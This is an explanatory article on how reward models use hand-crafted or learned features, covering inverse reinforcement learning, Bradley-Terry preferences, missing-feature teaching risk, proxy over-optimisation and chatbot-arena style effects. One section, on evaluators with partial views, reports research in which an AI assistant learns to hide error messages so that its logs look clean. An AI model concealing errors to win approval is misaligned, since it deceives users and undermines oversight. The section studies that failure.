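# Hand-Crafted and Learned Features in Reward Models

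## What are features in a reward model, and why do designers choose them by hand?

A reward model is a learned function that estimates how much people want a given state, behaviour or answer. Engineers train one when they cannot write the reward function by hand. A reward function gives every state of the world a number, which is higher for states that people like better. A machine can use this function to plan by searching for the behaviour that collects the most reward.

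*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses a common robotics example, in which an arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop. The owner wants the arm to keep the cup away from the laptop in case the coffee spills. The arm's makers do not know this in advance, so she has to convey it to the arm. She can guide the arm by hand through the whole motion (a demonstration), push it off its course halfway through (a correction), or watch two motions and pick the better one (a preference comparison). Inferring a reward function from behaviour, usually from demonstrations, is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which derives behaviour from a known reward.

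### A score built from features

A robot arm's raw state is a long list of numbers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates the coffee task with a seven-joint arm and describes each motion by 21 waypoints, each holding the joint angles and the position and rotation of every joint. That makes more than a thousand numbers per motion. A feature is a measured property that is closer than these numbers to how people think about spilled coffee. The paper uses four features that matter to the task: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the horizontal distance to the human, and how upright the cup is. It also adds features for four objects that do not matter, including an apple and a fork.

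Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for a list of weights, one per feature. The linear reward is

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each weight sets how much its feature counts and in which direction. A positive weight on distance from the laptop rewards staying farther away from it, and a weight of zero means that distance doesn't affect the reward. The reward of a whole path is the sum of the rewards of its states, which equals w·Φ, where Φ holds the feature totals along the path. A feature is hand-crafted if a designer chose and defined it before anyone collected preferences. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives "minimum distance to an obstacle" as a typical case.

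Because behaviour can have random results, it helps to average. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define its feature expectations as

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ],

the feature totals that the policy produces on average, with a discount γ below 1 that makes later moments count for less. The value of the policy is then simply w·μ(π). It follows that two policies with the same feature expectations are worth exactly the same, whatever the weights. All that a linear reward can register about a way of behaving is contained in those k numbers.

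### A model of imperfect choices

People slip, and a learner that took every choice as perfect would soon meet contradictions. The usual remedy is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often and the probability grows exponentially with reward:

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one formula covers most kinds of feedback once one asks what the options were. In a comparison they are the two motions on display, in a demonstration every motion the person could have made, and in a correction every push she could have given.

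With two options, A and B, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))).

Rewards affect the predicted choice only through their difference. If A's reward is higher by 1 and the rationality coefficient β is also 1, the predicted probability of picking A is about 73%; at β = 5 it is over 99%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfect rationality as β goes to infinity. Researchers often just fix a value for β, which is riskier than it looks. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful, which makes sense because the model then treats mistakes as strong evidence of a preference.

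The same formula is the standard way to train reward models for language models, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In this case, the options are two written answers, and a neural network computes each answer's score from its text, without a list of features chosen by a designer.

With a linear reward, if a person comparing two options never erred, each answer would rule out every weight vector on the wrong side of a flat boundary. Jeon and colleagues describe this as cutting the space of possible rewards in half. The boundary depends on how the two options differ in their features. In the paper's example, a robot crosses a room with a rug, and both paths end at the goal, so the person's answer gives no information about how much they care about reaching it.

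### From demonstrations to weights

Abbeel and Ng put feature expectations to direct use. Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, runs ordinary reinforcement learning to get the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats. It stops when no choice of weights gives the expert a margin above a small tolerance ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, and for any weight vector of length at most 1,

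|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

The learner therefore performs almost as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's true reward, without ever finding out what that reward is. This guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. It covers only performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the learned weights may be wrong.

Weights inferred from an expert's behaviour may be wrong because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for inverse reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, every feature has a weight of zero, so all behaviour is equally good and whatever the expert did was optimal.

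Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by asking for a probability distribution over paths. Many distributions reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. They pick the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that adds no preference among paths beyond what matching the features requires. When actions have predictable results, that distribution turns out to be

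P(path) = exp(w·Φ(path)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the noisily rational model again, with all paths as the options; β has dropped out because the size of the weights now does its work. To fit the weights, one repeatedly moves them in the direction

(features in the demonstrations) − (features the current weights predict).

When the two match, learning stops.

To illustrate one such step for the cup, suppose the arm has only three possible paths and the designer supplied two features, distance and uprightness, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights start at zero, so the three paths are equally likely, and the predicted features are their averages across the paths, 0.5 for distance and 0.8 for uprightness. The owner demonstrates the wide detour, which has a distance of 1.0 and an uprightness of 0.6. Subtracting the predicted features from the demonstrated ones gives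 +0.5 and −0.2, and with a step size of 1 these become the new weights. The three paths now have rewards of −0.13, 0.02 and 0.38, which the formula converts into new probabilities.

| Path | Distance from laptop | Uprightness of cup | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 0.1 | 0.9 | 33% | 26% |
| Slight detour | 0.4 | 0.9 | 33% | 30% |
| Wide detour | 1.0 | 0.6 | 33% | 44% |

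The predicted distance has risen from 0.5 to 0.58, so the next step for that weight will be a little smaller, 0.42.

The −0.2 is a mistake. The owner tipped the cup slightly as she reached around the laptop, so the learned reward now slightly favors a tilted cup. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem when people push a moving robot arm. Their update has the same form. It subtracts the planned path's features from the corrected path's features and adds a small multiple of the difference to the old weights. Pushing a many-jointed arm tends to change several features at once, which causes what they call unintended learning. To prevent this, they work out which single feature the person most likely meant to change and update only that feature's weight.

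### Why designers supply the list

One reason designers choose features by hand is that people find it easier to say what matters than how much it matters. Abbeel and Ng easily list a driver's concerns (following distance, the curb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed), but although both could drive, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. With hand-crafted features, the designer names the concerns and the algorithm learns the trade-offs between them from demonstrations.

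The other reason to choose features by hand is that a reward built from a few of them can be learned from little data. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, 15 features described the situation: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. Two minutes of driving were enough to convey a style. For a driver who avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the learned weight was −0.08 on collisions and +0.03 on the right lane. For a driver who tried to hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight was +0.23. Abbeel and Ng chose the final policies by inspection and had no true reward to score them against, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement of how well the method works. It also shows that when features are named, anyone can read the weights and check whether their signs make sense.

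Ziebart and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, using more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described any route with 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. This left 22 main weights to learn, rather than the more than 300,000 needed to give each segment its own preference. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The gain is modest, but the weights also apply to streets that none of the drivers had used.

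Theory agrees that short lists are cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on the method. Abbeel and Ng proved that a sufficient number of demonstrations is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and δ the accepted chance of failure. That grows slightly faster than k itself. Ziebart and colleagues point to bounds on the error in the estimated features that grow only with the logarithm of k, so a few superfluous features need not cost much. They still cost something. When Abbeel and Ng told their learner in advance which of 64 features in a grid world carried any reward, it needed fewer demonstrations.

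Without a hand-chosen list, a designer could use one feature for every combination of state and action, which Abbeel and Ng note would allow any reward function. Their grid world had 128 by 128 cells and four actions, so this would require 65,536 weights, and a demonstration would give no direct information about cells it never entered. A flexible function of the raw state, such as a neural network, can generalise to unvisited states, but it can do so in many ways. In Bobu and colleagues' cup example, one demonstration of a path around the laptop fits the intended preference, but it fits a preference for keeping the cup upright or for curved motions equally well. A learner whose only feature is distance from the laptop cannot learn either of those unintended preferences. Dennler and colleagues call learning a reward directly from sequences of states and actions "typically intractable", and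 they assume a map to features from the start.

The drawback is that the feature list also limits which preferences the learner can express. Bobu and colleagues stress that this is true no matter how powerful the function on top of the features is. For example, a neural network that receives only the distance to the laptop cannot learn that the owner cares about the table. They propose having people teach the features one at a time. Merker and colleagues accept features from any source, whether hand-crafted, learned or drawn from a language model, but their method also begins with a candidate list that somebody has supplied.

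### Three meanings of "bias"

Writers on reward learning use the word "bias" for three different things. One is the irrationality of the person who gives the feedback, such as risk aversion or myopia. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how a demonstrator plans instead of assuming it. They found that the gain over a wrong assumption was much smaller than the loss from switching to an approximate, learnable planner. This problem would exist even with a perfect set of features, and "irrationality" is a clearer name for it.

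Bias can also mean a systematic error in the preferences that a learner infers. A single tipped cup is noise that more demonstrations will average out. But if everyone who reaches around the laptop tips the cup, every demonstration errs in the same direction, and more demonstrations only increase the learner's confidence in a preference that nobody has.

The oldest of the three uses of "bias" in machine learning is neutral. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and Desjardins, 1995) quotes a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Every learner needs a bias in this sense, and the set of features it may use is one. In Gordon and Desjardins's example, a learner has to predict which blocks will stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays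 and a small red sphere that rolls off. If it can describe blocks only by size and colour, it will conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it can describe them only by shape, it will conclude that cubes are. Both rules fit the two examples, but they give different predictions for a small blue sphere. Gordon and Desjardins call a restriction correct if the truth is among the hypotheses it allows. Restricting the learner to size and colour is therefore incorrect, because it cannot use those features to express the rule that spheres roll.

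## What can a learner not find out when a feature that matters is missing?

A robot whose feature list omits something its owner cares about has the same problem as the learner that could describe blocks only by size and colour. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out exactly what such a robot cannot learn when the reward is linear. In their setup, the teacher's true reward is w·φ(s), with w scaled to length 1, and the learner receives only A·φ(s). They call the matrix A the learner's worldview.

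In the simplest case, A deletes features. If φ lists the cup's distance from the laptop and the cup's uprightness, A = (1 0) keeps the distance and drops the uprightness. A can also combine features. With A = (1 1), the learner receives only their sum.

The kernel of A is the set of all feature changes that A maps to zero. For A = (1 0), it contains changes in uprightness alone. For A = (1 1), it contains changes that raise one feature and lower the other by the same amount. If the feature expectations μ of two policies differ only by a vector in the kernel, the learner receives the same A·μ for both, and every reward it can build from its own features gives them the same value. More demonstrations don't help, because they only make the estimate of A·μ more precise.

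### Teaching risk

How much this matters depends on whether the teacher cares about the changes that the learner cannot see. Haug and colleagues measure this with the teaching risk,

ρ(A; w) = max { w·v : A·v = 0, ‖v‖ ≤ 1 },

which equals the length of the part of w that lies in the kernel. It is 0 when the learner's features capture everything the teacher cares about, and 1 when they capture nothing. Blurring two features together is not always harmful. For A = (1 1), the risk is |w₁ − w₂|/√2, which is zero if the teacher gives both features the same weight.

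Their first theorem turns the risk into a bound on performance. Suppose the learner imitates the teacher well as far as it can tell, so that ‖A(μ(teacher) − μ(learner))‖ < ε. Then

|w·μ(teacher) − w·μ(learner)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w)·D.

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to its kernel. The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a visible part, perpendicular to the kernel, and a part in the kernel. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), and since w has length 1, it changes the reward by less than ε/σ(A). The part in the kernel can be as long as D, and it changes the reward by at most ρ times its length.

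If the learner has all the features, A is the identity matrix, σ(A) is 1 and ρ is 0, so the bound becomes the ε that Abbeel and Ng guaranteed. If a feature is missing, better imitation shrinks only the first term of the bound, and changing the second requires changing A.

### Five cells in a row

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells. An agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. Each cell is its own feature, and the weight vector w is (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), divided by √2.5 so that its length is 1. The learner can tell only whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell's weight is zero, so w lies entirely in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1.

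The best policy moves to the right end and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image moves to the left end and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both pass through the middle cell equally often, so a learner that matches the demonstration perfectly may end up with either. Reflecting the row flips the sign of every reward, so the mirror image of the best policy is the worst policy. With a discount of 0.9 and unscaled weights, the best policy is worth about +6.2 and the worst about −6.2.

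The bound is nearly tight here. When the match is exact, one can replace D with the distance between the two policies' feature expectations, about 8.3. The actual reward gap with the scaled weights is about 7.8.

A teacher who knows about the mismatch can do better by demonstrating a mediocre policy, such as one that goes to the middle and then moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4. The learner may again pick the mirror image, but the two possible results are now worth about +2.1 and −2.1, so the worst case is much less bad.

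Giving the learner more features reduces the risk. The squared weights add up to 2.5, and the risk is the square root of the share that remains hidden:

| Cells the learner can recognise | Squared weight still hidden | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The risk of 0.77 is a worst case over all demonstrations. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy to a learner that can recognise cells 3 and 5, no other policy visits cell 5 as often, so a perfect match reproduces the best policy and the gap is zero. Haug and colleagues also gave learners random worldviews on a larger, 20-by-20 grid with 100 features. The learners' performance varied less as the risk fell, but many did well even at fairly high risk, especially when the discount was mild. With a mild discount, a learner loses little by taking longer to reach a reward, so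 it needs to know of only one good place, however distant.

### Would the best behaviour at least look wrong?

A learner might get some warning if no reward built from its incomplete feature list could explain an optimal demonstration. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can build from its own features, except the reward that is zero everywhere. The proof assumes that the feature expectations of all possible policies form a solid body with a smooth boundary, like a ball. Each point on such a boundary is optimal for only one direction of the weights. The learner can express only directions perpendicular to the kernel, so if the true direction has any component in the kernel, the learner has no nonzero reward that makes the optimal policy best.

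A finite decision process does not satisfy this assumption. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the standard result that the discounted frequencies with which policies take each action in each state form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners come from deterministic policies. Feature expectations are a linear function of those frequencies, so they also form a polytope. In the five-cell world, only the three inner cells offer a choice, so there are eight deterministic policies and at most eight corners. The polytope also isn't solid, because the expected visits to the five cells always add up to 1/(1−γ).

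At a corner, one policy is best for a whole range of weight directions, and the learner may be able to express one of them but not the true one. This happens in the five-cell world. A learner that can recognise only cell 5 has a teaching risk of 0.77, yet if it gives that cell a positive weight, the truly best policy is also best under its own reward. The proposition therefore fails there, and the learner behaves perfectly with no sign that a feature is missing. If someone closed off cell 5, the learner's reward would give it no reason to choose cell 4 over cell 1.

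The bound on performance still holds because it doesn't depend on smoothness. A second bound, on how bad the best policy can look under the learner's most favourable weights, also holds and shrinks to zero as the risk does. If a finite process has very many policies, its corners may be so blunt that the proposition is nearly right, but that would need checking case by case. These results don't settle whether a learner can notice a missing feature by other means.

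### Choosing which feature to teach

Since demonstrations alone can't remove the risk, Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features. Teaching a feature appends a row to A, which for a robot could mean installing another sensor. If the teacher could add any row, she would add w itself, which amounts to telling the learner the reward, and the risk would drop to zero. The researchers therefore limit her to a fixed set of teachable features. In each round of their algorithm, TRGreedy, the teacher adds the available feature that reduces the teaching risk most, and the learner then trains a new policy to match her demonstrations.

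In the five-cell world, starting from the middle cell, TRGreedy would pick one of the two end cells, either of which lowers the risk to 0.77. Cell 2 or cell 4 would lower it only to 0.95. On small grids with a few valuable cells and a few harmful ones, the first feature TRGreedy taught was usually one of those cells.

Haug and colleagues also compared TRGreedy with two alternatives, using 70 random teachable features and averaging the results over 100 random grids. TRGreedy did clearly better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature and keeping the best one, but that method was far slower and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm.

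TRGreedy requires the teacher to know the true weights, the full list of relevant features and the learner's matrix A. The owner of the coffee cup knows none of these in numerical form, so the method is more useful as an account of which missing features matter most (those with large weights that the existing features don't already cover) than as a procedure she could follow.

### When the evaluator is the one who cannot see

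The same algebra applies when the learner has every feature but the person judging it does not. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who compare behaviours after seeing only part of what happened. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the user takes a log without errors as a good sign, training on that user's feedback rewards hiding the errors.

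Lang and colleagues write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B, which gives the probability of each possible course of events given what the evaluator saw. The feedback depends on B·G, where G lists the true total reward of each course of events. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B, the learner can recover G only up to a constant and a linear subspace, which they call the ambiguity. Changes to G within that subspace do not affect the feedback, just as changes in the kernel of A do not affect what a learner with missing features receives. The ambiguity is zero in some settings but large enough in others to allow arbitrarily bad behaviour.

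*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) restates the problem in terms of features, assuming that people judge a behaviour by the features they believe it has. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only hovering in front of the ball. A learner with a model of this belief could attribute their feedback to grasping rather than hovering. The ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all the observations, linearly span every combination of features that can occur. Meeting this condition depends on what evaluators see as well as how many questions they answer. It also requires a model of their beliefs, which Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down exactly.

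### What optimisation does to the missing features

An imitator stays close to what somebody demonstrated, in the features it can see, but a machine that searches for the highest reward has no demonstrations to stay close to. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when such a machine receives a proxy, a reward that covers only some of the features people value.

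In their model, people want more of every feature, and each feature has a minimum. A cost function C that rises with every feature limits what is possible, so the features share limited resources. The machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy. Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy. That would increase the score, so the process would not yet have settled.

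Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy because these are easier to measure. Suppose the four features start at 1, 5, 5 and 7:

| State | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
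|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because revenue is low and the system can raise it with little loss of well-being. After the halfway point, every further gain in the proxy takes away more in diversity and well-being than it adds. Designers who tracked only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

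A feature at its minimum may not be disastrous, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss can become arbitrarily large. Their condition is that, for every level of true value u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and are worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that either violates the cost constraint or is worth less than u. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimisation pushes the true value down to u or below if an omitted feature has a low enough minimum. Compactness is guaranteed if value and cost are both sums over separate features, the marginal cost of each feature stays above some positive number, and the value gained per unit of cost falls toward zero as a feature grows.

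In the recommender example, the minimum is effectively zero, because lowering a feature below zero makes its square rise again, which frees no more resources. The loss therefore stops at 14.1.

Neth bases an objection on this point in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the example, two features x and y have a true value of x + y, a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and minimums of zero, and the proxy is x alone. Optimisation ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where the true value is about 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), which has a value of 6, but better than (2, 2), which has a value of 4, even though the compactness condition holds in both cases. The condition is also too strict, since it rules out any value function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

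Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The recommender meets the condition because its starting total is 18, while the best achievable total with diversity at zero is 17.3. Actual Balance is easier to check against a real case than compactness, because it involves comparing outcomes with the present state of the world.

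### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model help. One is to forbid the machine from affecting the omitted features. If the proxy equals the true value with those features frozen at their current levels, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. In the recommender example, freezing diversity at 5 and well-being at 7 brings revenue and quality to about 3.6 each, for a true value of 19.2. This is above the starting value of 18 but below the best possible value of 20.

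The other change is to let people replace the proxy over time. At each point they choose the features with the highest sensitivity, meaning the value gained per unit of resources, and hand over a new proxy before those features stop being the most sensitive. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the machine changes the world slowly relative to how often people update the proxy, and that it lowers an omitted feature only to raise one in the proxy. Without the second assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

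Combining the two changes gives the strongest result. If the omitted features stay frozen and each new proxy includes the most and least sensitive features, the process converges to the best possible state. In the example, revenue starts as the most sensitive feature and well-being as the least. Trading only these two against each other brings both to 5 and the total to 20 in one round.

Neth doubts that anyone could meet these requirements. People use proxies because they can't measure everything they value. The machine can freeze an omitted feature only if it can measure it, and people can rank features by sensitivity only if they know the true value function. A less demanding rule is to stop as soon as things get worse. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that can be hard to tell when the harm arrives late or has several causes.

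Karwowski and colleagues tested a stricter form of stopping early. They made proxies by blending a random true reward with another random reward, so their results concern inaccurate rewards in general, not only missing features. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell during optimisation. They explain this geometrically: optimising a proxy broadly aligned with the true reward moves the policy in the right direction until it reaches a flat side of the polytope. Further optimisation moves the policy along that side, which may lead away from what people want.

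Their stopping rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. With a correct limit, the rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. A designer who doesn't know which features are missing has little basis for setting that limit.

A proxy can fail even if it includes every feature people value. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that rise with every such feature but trade the features off differently than people do. They prove that optimising such a proxy can reduce the true value to a given level or below if and only if there is a state with a true value that low on the Pareto frontier, where no feature can increase without another decreasing. In one of their examples, an AI agent running a restaurant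 optimises for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely for more meals.

In the recommender example, the point with revenue at 10 and every other feature at zero is on the frontier. Optimizing some proxy that includes all four features therefore leads to that point, whose true value of 10 is worse than the 14.1 reached by leaving two features out. Cross and colleagues show only that such proxies exist and do not estimate how often training would produce one. But omitting a feature can also distort the weights on the remaining features, so a learner with an incomplete list may get the trade-offs wrong.

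## How does a missing feature distort the preferences that are inferred?

Suppose the owner of the coffee cup compares pairs of motions and cares only about the cup's distance from the laptop, but the arm's only feature is the cup's height above the table. In her kitchen, motions that keep the cup farther from the laptop also tend to lift the cup higher. She therefore tends to pick the motion with the higher cup, and the arm infers that she likes height. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

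### How the missing weight leaks into the others

For a comparison of motions A and B, let x₁ be A's height minus B's, and x₂ be A's distance minus B's. The owner's leaning towards A is

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ε,

where ε is random error. If she could state u as a number, a learner without x₂ could fit a straight line to u and x₁ by least squares. With plenty of data, the slope of that line is

cov(x₁, u) / var(x₁) = w₁ + w₂ · cov(x₁, x₂) / var(x₁).

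The fraction on the right is how much distance rises, on average, when height rises by one unit. The bias disappears only if the owner doesn't care about distance or the two differences are uncorrelated. In the example, she doesn't care about height, so w₁ is 0; let w₂ be 2. If both differences have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the slope is 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 rather than 0.

Usually she says only which motion she prefers. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, she picks A when u is above zero, and ε follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is about 3.29. The sociologist Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, derived what happens to the fitted weight in this case. Split x₂ into a part that follows x₁ and a remainder v, so that x₂ = ρx₁ + v, where ρ is the correlation. Then

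u = (w₁ + w₂ρ)x₁ + (w₂v + ε).

The last bracket now acts as the error, and its variance is 3.29 + w₂²·var(v). But a logistic model always assumes an error variance of 3.29, so fitting it rescales the weight:

b₁ ≈ (w₁ + w₂ρ) · √(3.29 / (3.29 + w₂²·var(v))).

For the cup, this gives 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90. The formula is approximate because the new error no longer has a logistic distribution. If the differences are normally distributed, the best-fitting weight is 0.84. The table shows some other cases, all with a weight of 2 on the missing distance feature.

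| True weight on height | Correlation of height and distance | Least-squares estimate | Logistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.84 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.14 |

In the last row the sign is wrong: the owner wants the cup higher, and the learner infers that she wants it slightly lower.

How much harm this does depends on whether the correlation lasts. A learner with a single positive weight always picks the higher motion. When the correlation is 0.6, that matches the owner's error-free choice in about 70% of comparisons. If the arm is moved to a kitchen where a low shelf forces wide motions to pass underneath it, so that the correlation becomes −0.6, agreement falls to about 30%, which is worse than chance. The correlation can also break in the first kitchen, because an arm that plans for the most height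 may lift the cup straight up over the laptop.

The same problem occurs with demonstrations. Suppose the distance feature is deleted from the earlier example, in which the owner demonstrated the wide detour. The only remaining feature is uprightness, which is 0.6 for the detour and 0.9 for the other two paths. A maximum-entropy learner can then match the demonstration only by making the weight on uprightness more and more negative, so the learned reward implies that the owner wants the cup tilted.

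### An unmodelled value looks like noise

In the fourth row of the table, the weight on height falls from 1 to 0.61 even though the missing feature is unrelated to height. The missing feature makes choices less predictable from the visible one, and a logistic model can represent that only with smaller weights. Least squares does not have this problem. Mood found the same effect in 1,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 cases each. The drop was smaller when the missing feature mattered less, with an average estimate of 0.84 when the missing feature's weight was 1 and 0.95 when it was 0.5.

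Mood also gives an example with artificial data on who goes to university. Intelligence and sex are uncorrelated in the data, but girls are much more likely to go. The weight on intelligence is 0.80 if the model leaves out sex and 0.99 if the model includes it.

In reward learning, a missing feature makes people look less rational than they are. An owner who always picks the motion with the larger value of x₁ + 2x₂ never errs, but a learner that receives only x₁ sees her pick the motion with more x₁ just 65% of the time. Under the noisily rational model, her other choices count as mistakes. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, acknowledge that a robot can confuse a preference outside its features with slight noise in the human's input. They expect this to happen more often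 when the robot can represent more rewards, since one of them will probably fit any single input fairly well. A missing feature also makes a fixed β riskier, because a value that suits a task in which the robot has every relevant feature will be too high for a task in which one is missing.

The shrinkage does less damage than the leak between correlated features. In *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, Cramer (2006) notes that shrinkage preserves the relative sizes of the remaining weights, and traces the argument to a 1985 paper by the economists Yatchew and Griliches. In Cramer's simulations, dropping one of two unrelated variables cut the estimated weight on the other from 1.00 to 0.66, but the remaining variable's average effect on the probability of the outcome stayed at 0.129. A robot that plans with the shrunken weights will still make the right trade-offs among the features it has.

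A missing feature becomes a problem when someone compares or adds weights from different people. Suppose two owners both have a weight of 1 on height, and the second also has a weight of 2 on something the robot cannot measure. The robot infers a height weight of 1 for the first owner and 0.61 for the second. If it adds their rewards to serve them both, the second owner gets less say about height only because she also cares about something else. Mood similarly warns sociologists that logistic weights from different groups, or from models with different variables, are not directly comparable, because the amount of unobserved variation may differ.

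### Why the training data don't reveal the error

For the owner who cares only about distance, the height-only model correctly predicts about 65% of her choices. Her choices are noisy, so even her true reward would predict only about 78% of them. A developer who doesn't know that limit can't tell how many of the model's wrong predictions come from noise. The predicted probabilities also look right. When the model gives a motion a 70% chance, she picks it about 70% of the time. Testing the model on new comparisons from the same kitchen gives the same results. The model's error about her preferences shows only in comparisons where height and distance diverge more than usual.

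Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove the distortion caused by a missing feature. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, simulated contests in which one side of every pair had an advantage unrelated to its merit, as a home team does. A Bradley-Terry model that left out the advantage misestimated merit. The error grew with the size of the advantage and did not shrink as competitors were added, even though every pair met and the number of contests therefore grew too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) covers a related case, in which the learner has every feature but measures them inaccurately. The inaccurate features leave a bias even when there is enough data to make the statistical error small.

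### Evidence from votes on chatbots

The researchers know the true weights in these simulations. Real people's weights are unknown, but researchers can still check how much an estimated weight changes when they add a feature. The largest sets of human comparisons for this purpose come from chatbot arenas, websites where visitors read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The basic Bradley-Terry model for such votes gives each chatbot a single number, its strength. If voters also like long or neatly formatted answers, that number includes the appeal of the chatbot's style.

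LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that when the organisers of Chatbot Arena added answer length and three kinds of formatting to the model, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Including length also changed the weights on formatting, with the weight on lists falling from 0.111 to 0.031. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists had come from length. The adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

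Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, repeated the exercise with about 137,000 French votes on 116 models and a longer list of features. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when the difference in a feature increases by one standard deviation. Every estimate accounts for which chatbot wrote the answer.

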